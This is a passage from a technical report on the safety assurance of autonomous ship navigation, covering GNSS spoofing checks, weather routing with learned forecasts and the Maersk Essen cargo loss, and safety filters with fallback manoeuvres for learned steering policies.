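| Another ship's GNSS spoofed | Correct | Correct | That ship displaced |
| Invented AIS track | Correct | No echo | A phantom ship |

In the crossing from the first section, the target is 4 miles east and 4 miles north of own ship, and the CPA is zero. If spoofing moves own ship's calculated position 1 mile west and the software subtracts that position from the target's AIS position, **r** becomes (5, 4) instead of (4, 4). TCPA rises from 16 to 18 minutes and CPA from zero to 0.7 miles, so own ship appears set to pass ahead of the target. A planner with a half-mile CPA threshold would hold course, and the ships would collide.

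Radar still gives the correct CPA of zero. A planner that relies on it turns 45 degrees to starboard at once and passes 2.2 miles from the target, as before. But a long shoal lies 2.5 miles east of own ship's original track. The ship runs aground on the shoal after 14 minutes, when the chart display still shows a mile of clear water between them.

Radar tracking can also go wrong if it uses GNSS data. The software works out a target's actual course by adding own ship's velocity to the relative motion that radar measures. A false GNSS speed would leave the closest point of approach correct but could make a crossing vessel look like one being overtaken, which changes who must give way. Taking speed from the log and heading from the compass avoids this.

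When an AIS target has no radar echo, the planner has to decide whether it is real. Ignoring all such targets would filter out phantoms, but also small boats that radar has missed. Turning for all of them would let anyone with a transmitter divert the ship.

A learned policy has no particular protection against a false position. On the 17-ton vessel described earlier, the error would shift the coastline in the policy's overhead picture, but the shifted coastline would still look ordinary.

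### Independent checks and their limits

Near land, radar is one of the best checks on a ship's position. Software can match echoes from the coast to the chart, and any shift between them reveals a position error. On Royal Majesty, a longer radar range would have shown Nantucket where the officers expected open sea. The method does not work far from land, and it can match the wrong object. Royal Majesty's chief officer saw a buoy on radar when and where he expected one, but it was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles from the traffic lane.

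An echo sounder can show that a position is wrong, for example if the chart gives 30 metres and the sounder measures 6, but it can rarely confirm that a position is right, because many places have the same depth. Bearings to lighthouses and headlands don't depend on satellites, but they need good visibility, and a machine-learning camera system that takes them can misidentify an unfamiliar coast.

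Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any radio signal. Their small errors build up, so many systems regularly correct them with GNSS, which can make them dependent on it. Royal Majesty's autopilot similarly reset its own estimate to the GPS position whenever that position passed the 200-metre check. If a spoofer shifted the GPS position by 10 metres a minute and such a system reset itself every minute, the alarm would never sound, although the error would grow by 600 metres an hour.

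Integrity monitoring checks whether the satellite signals agree with one another. A receiver needs four satellites for a position, a fifth to detect that one is faulty, and a sixth to identify which one. The check works well against a single faulty satellite, but a spoofer who imitates all the satellites can make the false signals agree. The receiver therefore also needs to check for sudden changes in signal strength or in its clock.

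Ships could also find their position using signals from communications satellites and mobile phone masts, as The Conversation's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes. Phone masts would help only near the coast.

### A consistency test in numbers

Suppose a ship compares its sideways position from GNSS with one from radar once a minute. The GNSS error has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the radar error 49 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of

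$$\sigma = \sqrt{10^2 + 49^2} \approx 50 \text{ metres}.$$

The system sounds an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The table assumes normally distributed errors that are independent from one minute to the next.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance that one check misses a 150-metre displacement | Chance that one check misses a 300-metre displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 66 a day | 16% | Less than 0.01% |
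| 150 metres | 4 a day | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200 metres | 1 in 11 days | 84% | 2% |

No crew would tolerate 66 false alarms a day, but the threshold that nearly eliminates them also misses most 150-metre displacements. In a channel 200 metres wide, a position error that large could put the ship aground.

Averaging ten checks reduces the standard deviation to about 16 metres. With a threshold of 75 metres, the test would then raise a false alarm about twice in a million tests and miss a 150-metre displacement about once in a million. But averaging delays the result by ten minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots covers 2.5 miles. It also reduces only random errors. If the software has matched the radar echo to the wrong headland, all ten checks contain the same mistake.

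A much cruder test would have caught the error on Royal Majesty. Its navigator expected GPS and Loran-C positions to agree within a mile near Bermuda, so a designer could have set the alarm for a 2-mile difference to avoid false alarms. The ship drifted at an average of half a knot, so the alarm would have sounded after about four hours, some 30 hours before the grounding.

### Which source to distrust

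When two position sources disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong. A third source can show this, but only if it is independent. On Royal Majesty, a majority vote among the GPS receiver, the autopilot's estimate and Loran-C would have rejected Loran-C, the only correct source.

A workable rule would therefore group the sources by what they depend on and give each group one vote. Two GPS receivers would count as one source against spoofing. Two dead-reckoning estimates that use the same speed log would also count as one. If two groups agree and a third disagrees, the system stops using the third. It should use that source again only after the source has agreed with independent measurements for a set time, not as soon as the signal returns.

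If only two groups are left and they disagree, the system can keep both positions and choose a manoeuvre that is safe from either. In the example with the shoal, the ship could slow at once to 5 knots and pass 2.5 miles from the target without turning east (ignoring the time it takes to slow). It would still need enough clear water around its original track to allow for the difference between the two positions.

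An assessor can test all of this in a simulator by shifting the satellite position while leaving the radar picture correct. The tests should include a sudden jump, a slow drift and a signal that comes back with a false position after an outage. A falsification program could also search over the size and direction of the shift, and the requirement it tests could include distance from shoals as well as from ships.

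## Route optimisation in rare heavy weather

Collision avoidance deals with the next few minutes of a voyage, while weather routing chooses the ship's course and speed days ahead, which determines the seas it will meet. A poor choice can cause a ship to lose its cargo even when no other vessel is near.

### What the program minimises

A routing system combines a weather forecast, a model of how the ship behaves in waves, a set of limits and a search program. Suppose the voyage consists of legs numbered *i*. On each leg the ship sails at speed *v* for *t* hours in forecast weather *w*, and burns *F* tonnes of fuel an hour. The program solves

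$$\min_{\text{route},\,v}\ \sum_i F(v_i,w_i)\,t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i t_i \le T,\quad H_i \le H_{\max},\quad \varphi_i \le \varphi_{\max}.$$

Here *T* is the time available, *H* is the significant wave height (roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves) and φ is the predicted roll angle. Some operators set a limit on wave height but not on roll angle.

A typical search program covers the ocean with a grid, drops every leg that breaks a limit, and keeps the route that uses the least fuel to reach each remaining point at each time. Learned models can replace the physical models that predict the weather, the fuel use and the ship's motions.

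Engineers train fuel models on noon reports, the crew's daily summaries, or on automatic logs. The survey *Machine Learning for Naval Architecture, Ocean and Marine Engineering* (2021) describes a comparison of several such models by Gkerekos and colleagues, and a later route optimiser by Gkerekos and Lazakis that uses a neural network to estimate fuel consumption. A noon report gives one figure for about 24 hours, so two hours of violent weather barely affect the average.

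Learned wave forecasts are newer. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, added waves to the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They report a gain of about one day in forecast skill over physics-based models for nearly all the marine variables they evaluated.

ECMWF's physical wave model divides the waves at each grid point into 1,296 components, one for each combination of 36 frequencies and 36 directions. The learned model instead predicts the overall height, mean period and mean direction, plus the height in six bands of long waves. If local waves come from the north and an equally strong swell comes from the west, the mean direction is north-west, although no waves come from there. This matters because a ship's rolling depends on the direction and period of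 the swell.

### Few records from the worst seas

Captains avoid severe weather, so a ship's log contains few hours of it, and in those hours the captain has usually slowed down or turned to an easier heading. A fuel or motion model trained on the log therefore has to extrapolate when the optimiser evaluates a route that meets the same waves at full speed or from another direction.

Testing can hide this weakness. If engineers split a log at random, one second of a storm may go into the training set and the next into the test set, so the model scores well on weather it was trained on. Holding back whole voyages is a harder test. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) examines validation using data recorded once a second on a Canadian Coast Guard ship.

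An optimiser makes the remaining errors worse because it favours routes whose fuel use the model underestimates. Suppose ten routes would each burn 400 tonnes, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 385 tonnes, so the program will report a saving of about 15 tonnes even though the ship still burns 400. With 100 routes, the false saving grows to about 25 tonnes. Errors are likely to be largest in severe seas, so routes through those seas are more likely to produce the lowest estimate.

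The same thing happens with risk. In this invented example, fuel costs $600 a tonne and a major cargo loss costs $20 million.

| | Northern route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 400 tonnes, $240,000 | 430 tonnes, $258,000 |
| True chance of a major loss | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Model's estimate of that chance | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| True expected cost | $300,000 | $262,000 |
| Estimated cost | $250,000 | $262,000 |

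The program chooses the northern route to save $12,000, but this raises the expected cost by $38,000. Correcting the error from experience would be slow, because a ship has a 94 per cent chance of making 20 northern voyages without a major loss, and it would save fuel on every one. The northern route is the better choice only if its risk of a major loss is below 0.11 per cent per voyage. By the rule of thumb given earlier, showing that would take about 2,700 voyages without such a loss.

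A fixed limit on wave height stops the program from accepting more danger to save fuel, but the cheapest route often has forecast waves just below the limit. If the limit is 5 metres, the forecast is 4.9 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.7 metres, the ship has a 44 per cent chance of meeting waves above 5 metres. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the operator would have to apply a limit of about 3.8 metres to the forecast.

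### Training a forecast model without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). They used FourCastNet, which predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to reach later times. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

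The researchers made five versions of the training set and trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. They measured each storm's strength by its central pressure in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, which understates the strength of cyclones, they counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

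| Left out of the training set | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though consistently too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5), also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Partly successful in that ocean |
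| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in that ocean |

The random deletion shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure. When the researchers started forecasts from a storm that was already intense, the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened it towards strengths in their training data. Nothing in the output indicated an error. These networks also matched the others on cyclone tracks and global weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

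The regional results are more encouraging, because networks trained on strong cyclones from other oceans could forecast intensification in an ocean whose strong cyclones had been left out of training. Many of the storms they forecast fell well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Every training set also included strong storms from outside the tropics, which have equally low pressures, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the storms' different physics. A rare event may therefore be predictable if something physically similar has happened elsewhere.

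A correct track is the most useful part of a cyclone forecast for a ship, because it lets the routing program keep clear of the storm. If the forecast underestimates the storm's strength, however, the area where forecast waves exceed the limit shrinks, and the program selects a route closer to the storm. The experiment covered one fairly early model and one kind of storm. Its designers expect the result to apply to similar models but describe the wider implications as speculative.

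### Newer forecasts and a dispute about scoring

Forecasts of cyclone strength have since improved. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model's five-day forecasts of cyclone position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes). The model also forecast intensity better than a specialised American hurricane model. The team has published its forecasts in real time since June 2025.

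That is much stronger evidence than a laboratory score, but it tests something different from the deletion experiment, because the team retrained the model for each test year on all data up to the end of the previous year, including strong cyclones.

Other leading models also forecast winds that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a learned model called FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple correction to ECMWF's learned model can make its intensity forecasts competitive with the best operational ones. A routing company therefore needs to know whether its supplier applies such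 a correction.

Studies of extreme weather in general seem to contradict one another. Zhang et al. (2026) found learned models worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori (2024) found them slightly better at forecasting the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three learned models with ECMWF's main physics-based model and found that the ranking depended on which score was used. The learned models erred mostly by missing extremes, and the physics-based model mostly by raising false alarms.

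One of their scores, on which the learned models generally did better, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. With a threshold of 20 metres per second, the penalty is 12 points for forecasting 22 when 18 occurs, and 4 points for forecasting 18 when 22 occurs. For a ship, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, since a miss can mean lost cargo and a false alarm means a detour. Scoring only the extremes that occurred is no better, because a forecaster could then score well by predicting a storm every day.

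A routing company should weight the two errors by their consequences for the ship and test over the ocean, because Biegert and colleagues' main results cover land. The main results of *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also cover land. That paper found that learned ensembles outperformed ECMWF's, but only for heat.

### Maersk Essen, 2021

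On 16 January 2021, the container ship Maersk Essen lost 689 containers north of Hawaii while following a course a routing company had recommended. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Marine accident report on Maersk Essen's loss of cargo* (2022) explains how both the crew and the routing company overlooked the danger. The report describes routing tools that rely on forecasts, thresholds and formulas, and does not attribute any of the failure to machine learning.

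The ship was sailing from Xiamen to Los Angeles. Its crew had asked the company, Weathernews (WNI), for a route with waves of no more than 5 metres. On 14 January, WNI advised the ship to turn further south and increase its speed to 18 knots to avoid waves above 6 metres. The master took the new course but stayed at 10 to 11 knots, because Los Angeles had no berth until 28 January and the ship could run short of fresh water while waiting at anchor.

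Two days later the ship was moving comfortably in a swell of about 6 metres from behind. Around 6 a.m. it suddenly rolled 15 degrees to each side, then settled. Soon afterwards WNI sent a warning about worse weather later that day, but it did not cover the kind of rolling that followed. The chief officer decided to pass the warning on at the 8 o'clock meeting. Shortly after 8 the ship rolled up to 30 degrees, according to a calculation by the Technical University of Hamburg. The crew had secured the cargo for 19.18 degrees. Some of them were minutes from going on deck to check the lashings.

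The swell was higher than the planning limit, so strictly enforcing the limit would have excluded it. But the ship had sailed through waves of 5 to 7 metres on 12 and 13 January with only an occasional heavy roll, so wave height alone does not explain why 16 January was so much worse.

### How parametric rolling builds up

DMAIB concluded that the most likely cause was parametric rolling, in which passing waves repeatedly change a ship's stability. The hull resists heeling less than in calm water when a wave crest is amidships, and more when a trough is. If the ship meets two waves during each full roll, it rights itself strongly, then resists weakly as it heels to the other side, so each roll is larger than the last.

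This needs waves about as long as the ship, a hull that damps rolling poorly, and a sufficient wave height, which differs from ship to ship. The swell was about 350 metres long, the same as Maersk Essen's length between perpendiculars. The time between waves must also be close to half the ship's natural roll period. For waves of period *T*<sub>W</sub> seconds and a ship at *V* knots, the time between waves is

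$$T_E = \frac{3T_W^2}{3T_W + V\cos\alpha},$$

where α is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction the waves come from. After the accident, the ship's owner, Maersk, gave the crew a spreadsheet that uses this formula. It warns of parametric rolling when the roll period divided by *T*<sub>E</sub> is within 10 per cent of 2, that is, between 1.8 and 2.2.

The table shows the results of that test with α at 211 degrees, the spreadsheet's value for this case. The three roll periods come from WNI, the spreadsheet and the university's calculation for this particular ship. Later reconstructions of the weather put the swell period at 15 or 18 seconds.

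| Roll period used | 11 knots, 15-second swell | 11 knots, 18-second swell | 18 knots, 15-second swell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4 seconds (WNI) | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| 40.3 seconds (spreadsheet) | 2.12, warning | 1.85, warning | 1.77 |
| 42.8 seconds (university) | 2.26 | 1.96, warning | 1.88, warning |

With the ship-specific roll period and a 15-second swell, the test gives a warning at the 18 knots WNI recommended, but not near the speed at which the ship lost its containers. This supports DMAIB's view that the master's decision not to speed up was unrelated to the rolling, since WNI's advice was about a different hazard.

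WNI's figure for the ship's roll period is close to the result of a general formula that does not apply to container ships of this size. In its report after the accident, WNI still rated the risk during the voyage as high, so its software may have used other criteria as well. DMAIB could not establish whether anyone had run that analysis before the accident.

DMAIB recommends a broad margin around dangerous speeds calculated from forecasts, and encourages companies to test warnings based on the ship's actual motion. Those warnings also have limits. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297* cautions that once extreme rolling starts, it may be impossible to stop it before containers are lost.

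A learned motion model could easily repeat the crew's mistake. Training data ending on 15 January would have included days of rough seas with little rolling, much like the experience the master relied on. The dangerous combinations of speed, heading and swell also occupy narrow ranges, so a smooth model can average them out. An optimiser that slows the ship to save fuel also reduces the roll damping that forward speed provides.

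### Comparing savings with safety

A ship sails only one route, so nobody can measure how much fuel it would have burned on another. To claim a saving, a supplier has to simulate the alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine the result. If the supplier compares the optimised route with the shortest one, sailed at constant speed through a storm that any captain would have avoided, the software gets credit for savings the captain would have made anyway. If the supplier uses the same fuel model to choose the route and estimate the saving, the estimate will include the imaginary 15 tonnes from the earlier example.

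A hindcast test replays past voyages. For a fair test, each route must be chosen using only the forecasts available at the time, then scored with the best later reconstruction of the weather. Even those reconstructions disagree. For Maersk Essen, three sources put the swell height at 6.0, 6.0 and 7.9 metres, and the table above shows how much the difference in swell period alone matters. The inputs should also match what the ship did. WNI's plan of 16 January assumed 13.5 knots and arrival on the 22nd, although the master had told the company that he was keeping to a lower speed and would arrive on the 28th.

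The strongest test of fuel savings would be to assign routing advice to voyages at random and compare measured fuel use. If fuel use varies by 10 per cent between otherwise similar voyages and the software saves 3 per cent, the test would need about 175 voyages in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A fleet making 2,000 voyages a year could finish the test in just over two months.

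Safety is much harder to measure. If the software cut major cargo losses from one in 1,000 voyages to one in 2,000, the same test would need about 47,000 voyages in each group, or 47 years for that fleet. A company can therefore have good evidence that its product saves fuel and almost none that it prevents cargo losses. It could get more safety evidence from recorded rolls above, say, 15 degrees, which are more common than lost containers. Maersk Essen rolled that far two hours before the accident.

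Replaying known accidents would also help. A routing product should flag the conditions Maersk Essen met on 16 January 2021 across the plausible range of swell periods, without flagging so many ordinary days that crews ignore it. Its hard limits should apply to roll angle as well as wave height, with a margin for errors in both the forecast and the ship model. For Maersk Essen, the relevant roll angle was 19.18 degrees, the value used for securing the cargo. An assessor should check that the optimiser cannot exceed such a limit, however much fuel that would save.

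### What the master has to approve

Besides the route and a fuel estimate, a voyage plan submitted for the master's approval under the MASS Code should show the intended speeds, the motion limits, the roll period for the current cargo, and the legs on which the forecast or the ship model is least reliable.

A plan needs a new check when part of it changes. WNI's advice of 14 January compared three options: a new course at higher speed, the old course at higher speed, and the old course at the old speed. The master chose a fourth combination, the new course at the old speed, and told WNI by email. WNI did not reply.

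## Safety filters and fallback manoeuvres

A hard limit on roll angle protects a ship even when the routing program's fuel model is wrong, because a separate check rejects any route that exceeds the limit. Engineers can protect a ship from a faulty steering policy in a similar way, by having a simpler program approve or block each of the learned planner's commands before it reaches the rudder and engine.

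### A planner, a monitor and a backup

A safety filter combines a monitor, which predicts where each command proposed by the planner would take the ship, with a method for replacing bad commands. The backup is a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to analyse in advance, such as turning away and slowing down. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the ship's safety should not depend on it.

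Checking that the next few seconds are free of collisions is not enough. A ship doing 15 knots half a mile from a breakwater has not hit anything, but it may already be unable to stop in time. The filter therefore needs a set *S* of states from which the backup can keep the ship safe indefinitely. If *x* is the ship's present state, *u* the planner's command and *f*(*x*, *u*) the predicted state one step later, the filter applies

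$$u^* = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,u') \in S.$$

If the command *u* keeps the ship in *S*, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest command that keeps the ship in *S*. The backup's command is available from any state in *S*, so a ship that starts in *S* stays there as long as the prediction is right.

Suppose the backup is an emergency stop that takes 1 mile from 15 knots. The filter checks every 30 seconds, in which time the ship covers an eighth of a mile. The filter lets the ship continue towards the breakwater until it is 1.125 miles away, then starts the stop. If a heavy cargo has lengthened the real stopping distance to 1.3 miles, the ship hits the breakwater even though the filter worked as designed.

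The unfamiliar-image detectors and position checks described in earlier sections are also runtime monitors, because they look for faults while the ship is sailing. A safety filter adds a direct link from the monitor to the controls.

### Removing unlawful manoeuvres

Krasowski and Althoff's *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* adds a filter to a learned policy that steers a simulated 175-metre container ship. The policy normally chooses one of seven accelerations and one of seven turning rates. Before each choice, a program classifies the encounter and removes every option that would break a formal version of the COLREGs, a technique called action masking.

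| Situation | What the policy may still choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | Any combination |
| Own ship must stand on | Keep course and speed |
| Own ship must give way, head-on or crossing | Starboard turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Own ship is overtaking | Verified turns to one side, chosen from the two ships' headings |
| Emergency | Only the command from a hand-written emergency controller |

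A give-way turn has to change the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, so that the other crew can notice it. The program then extends the manoeuvre in 40-second pieces, up to 200 seconds, until it finds a manoeuvre that keeps the ships apart and leaves no collision course for the next seven minutes. For this check, it assumes the other ship holds its course and speed.

The emergency check allows for the possibility that the other ship is breaking the rules. The program calculates every position the other ship could reach within three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. With the study's limits, a ship moving at 5 metres per second could end up about 730 metres to either side of its straight track. If own ship's present course enters that region, the emergency controller takes over and normally steers behind the other ship. If the other ship is almost dead ahead,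 own ship first turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is coming up from behind, own ship speeds up, provided that this is certain to be enough.

Krasowski and Althoff trained ten policies of each kind and tested them on 600 constructed encounters that they had kept out of training.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Time under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic rules, no filter | 86.8% | 3.13% | – |
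| Rules in the reward, no filter | 90.7% | 2.85% | – |
| Filter in training and testing | 86.3% | 0 | 6.2% |
| Rules in the reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 10.0% |

The filtered policies also broke none of the encoded rules. In these tests, rewarding a policy for following the rules hardly reduced collisions, while removing the unlawful options eliminated them. However, the filtered policies were slightly less likely to reach the goal and took longer, averaging 647 seconds compared with 544 for the policies with rules in the reward. Cui and colleagues also found in simulation that removing unsafe headings worked better than rewarding safe ones.

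Adding the filter to policies trained without it nearly halved their success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think the filter probably pushed those policies into situations they had rarely or never encountered in training. A shipowner therefore cannot assume that a filter bought separately will work well with an existing policy.

Each row of the table covers 6,000 runs, with ten policies each tested in 600 encounters. If the runs were all independent, the rule of thumb given earlier would put the filtered policies' collision rate below 0.05 per cent. But every policy was tested in the same 600 encounters, so the evidence is weaker. A smaller test used 49 encounters rebuilt from AIS records off the US coast. Each kind of unfiltered policy collided in two of 490 runs (0.41 per cent). The filtered policies had no collisions, but a difference of two is too small to show much.

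### What Krasowski and Althoff proved

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the program's diagram of situations, with its conditions for switching between them, satisfies the formal rules in their order of priority. From this they prove that a policy restricted to the remaining options complies with those rules. Neither proof rules out collisions. The COLREGs do not define how to minimise risk in an emergency, so there was no formal requirement against which to prove the emergency controller, and its record of no collisions comes from tests.

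They also did not prove that a lawful manoeuvre always exists. An emergency could arise halfway through a give-way turn if the program recognised the encounter too late, so they adjusted the thresholds by hand and left the proof to future work.

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

- the ships are on the open sea, with no shoals or traffic lanes;
- there is only one other ship, and both ships are under engine power;
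- own ship moves exactly as its model predicts;
- the filter receives the other ship's position and movement without error;
- no encounter is under way at the start.

The ship model is the easiest of these to check. With the study's strongest braking, the simulated ship could stop from 9.5 metres per second in about 190 metres, little more than its own length. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow up to 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop with the engine full astern, which would be 2.6 kilometres for this ship. The emergency controller relies mainly on turning, so the short stopping distance does not invalidate every manoeuvre, but the tests need repeating with a realistic hull. The existing tests could not reveal the problem because the simulator and the filter used the same equations.

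### A filter that looks 25 seconds ahead

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe continuation at every step instead of working from a list of permitted actions. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) tested one on a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*. An optimiser computes a sequence of 50 commands, half a second apart, keeping the first as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The predicted track must stay clear of obstacles and end in a state from which a simple controller can keep the vessel close to its final position. The vessel carries out the first command, then the filter repeats the calculation. The 25-second sequence corresponds to about three and a half minutes for a full-size ship, because time in model tests scales with the square root of length.

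In 300 runs through waters rebuilt from maps and AIS records around the Trondheim fjord, the filtered policy collided three times. It had no collisions in the 100 runs straight across the fjord, where an unfiltered policy had 17. The filter had an advantage in this comparison because it received the other ships' velocities and the unfiltered policy did not.

Vaaler and colleagues explain that in one of the three collisions, a ship crossing ahead at a safe distance turned to starboard towards own ship. The filter had predicted that the other ship would follow a straight track, and own ship could no longer turn or slow down in time. The other ships replayed recorded tracks and could not react to own ship, so a real crew on the crossing ship might have behaved differently.

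The mathematics also does not fully guarantee safety. The optimiser can break the distance limit with a penalty, so it always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe. The proof of the final condition covers only a simplified, linear model of the ship. The condition also measures the distance to where the other ships will be after 25 seconds and ignores their later movement.

Because the filter changes the policy's commands as little as possible, it acts at the last moment before a collision becomes unavoidable. The COLREGs, however, require early and substantial action, and the filter contains no traffic rules that would make it comply. The planner therefore has to make the early, lawful turn, and the filter should rarely have to act.

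A policy can also come to depend on its filter. When Vaaler and colleagues trained a policy with the filter on and no penalty for using it, then switched the filter off, the policy avoided collisions with fixed obstacles in only 23 per cent of runs. Penalising the policy each time the filter corrected it raised this to 94 per cent. Developers should therefore also test a policy with the filter off, because one that scores perfectly with the filter on may still rely on it to avoid collisions.

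### Traffic rules and shoals in one calculation

Unlike these two filters, Patil and colleagues' conventional planner handles the traffic rules and grounding together. It picks the permitted velocity closest to the ship's intended velocity. To account for shoals, a program covers each shallow area on the chart with circles and treats every circle as a stationary obstacle. In two examples, the circles covered about a third more area than the shoals when the possible circle centres were 100 metres apart, and about a quarter more when they were 40 metres apart. In a narrow channel, the excess could make the planner avoid safe water.

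The planner passed two simulated tests, one against a single ship and one against two. Its slowest calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds allowed between calculations. But the ships passed as close as 552 metres (0.3 miles), far below the 1 mile that the Nautical Institute recommends even in restricted waters.

If no velocity meets all the constraints, the planner commands a stop. But zero is also a velocity, so stopping must break at least one constraint too, perhaps because another ship is heading for the spot where own ship would stop. The ship also takes time to stop, and its speed while slowing may be in the forbidden range.

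### Where the guarantee ends

A safety filter cannot steer a ship around a vessel that is missing from the filter's input. In one of Vaaler and colleagues' experiments, the filter received only lidar data and no longer prevented every collision with moving ships during training. It prevented all of them once it received the ships' positions and velocities.

Imprecise tracks are easier to handle than missing ones. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps further from a ship when its position is less certain. During training, the policy also learns less from tracks whose stated uncertainty does not match their actual errors. In simulations with ten other ships, more than it had trained with, the system succeeded in 82.0 per cent of runs. The other ships all held straight courses,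 and the filter received a track for each one.

Other ships that turn unexpectedly call for a more cautious prediction. In Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, each boat assumes that every other vessel will do the worst thing it can. The method uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast two boats may close as the gap shrinks. If *d* is the distance between them and *r* the smallest safe distance, a simple version is

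$$h = d^2 - r^2, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h.$$

With *r* at 100 metres and *k* at 0.05 per second (invented values), the boats may close at up to 6.7 metres per second when they are 300 metres apart, up to 2.1 metres per second at 150 metres, and not at all at 100 metres. If the other boat approaches at 5 metres per second, own boat must be retreating at 2.9 metres per second or more when the gap is 150 metres. The method therefore assumes that own boat can move at least as fast as the others, which is not true of a container ship facing a fast ferry.

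Paine and colleagues tested the filter on the water with three uncrewed boats and one crewed boat, and got the best results by combining it with COLREGs behaviour. Gonzalez-Garcia, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods*, tested a similar filter on a real robot boat in narrow spaces. Their boat can push itself in any direction, which most cargo ships cannot do at speed. These trials show that the calculations run in real time on small craft but provide little evidence about large ships.

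The rules can also conflict when several ships are nearby. Zhang and colleagues treat avoiding a collision as a constraint and the turn required by the COLREGs as a preference, so their filter can break a traffic rule to prevent a collision. Rule 2 allows this in immediate danger. However, a filter built this way cannot guarantee compliance with the rules, unlike Krasowski and Althoff's.

A calculation can also finish too late. A filter can guard against this by storing the last safe continuation it found. If no new answer arrives by the deadline, the ship follows the stored one, which remains safe only as long as the other ships move as predicted. Measurements of computing time should include the worst case on the ship's own computer in dense traffic, because some calculations can miss the deadline even when the average time is well within it.

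### Stopping takes minutes, and a stopped ship drifts

A ship can't pull over when it detects a fault, as a car often can, so its fallback manoeuvre has to suit the waters around it. IMO's limit for an emergency stop is 15 ship lengths, so a ship as long as Genbu may need 1.1 nautical miles. If it slowed evenly from 15 knots, stopping in that distance would take almost nine minutes. Running the propeller astern also makes the rudder much less effective, so the ship may swing to one side.

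A stopped ship drifts with the wind and current. At 1 knot, it would drift from the middle of a channel a quarter of a mile wide to the edge in seven and a half minutes. In the open ocean, with the nearest shoal 100 miles away, it would take about four days to reach the shoal. Heavy seas are the greater danger there, because a stopped ship usually turns side-on to the waves and rolls.

Stopping can also endanger the ships behind. Suppose own ship is in a traffic lane at 15 knots and another ship follows 1 mile astern at 18 knots. If own ship holds its speed, the follower will catch up in 20 minutes. If own ship slows to 10 knots, that falls to about eight minutes, and if it makes an emergency stop, to less than seven. The follower must keep clear under Rule 13, but a sudden stop takes away most of the time its crew has to notice and turn.

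| Fallback | Open ocean | Traffic lane | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep steering | Usually gains time, but can worsen rolling | Ships behind close faster | Often suitable, until the ship is too slow to steer |
| Hold course and speed | Suitable while the way ahead is clear | Predictable for others, until the next bend or crossing | Minutes at most before the ship reaches a bank or berth |
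| Hold position | Needs thrusters that few cargo ships have | Blocks the lane | Possible with thrusters or tugs |
| Anchor | Usually too deep | Rule 10 tells ships to avoid it as far as practicable | Possible at low speed, with room to swing |
| Hand over to a person | Often enough time | Depends on the traffic | Safe only if the person is already prepared |

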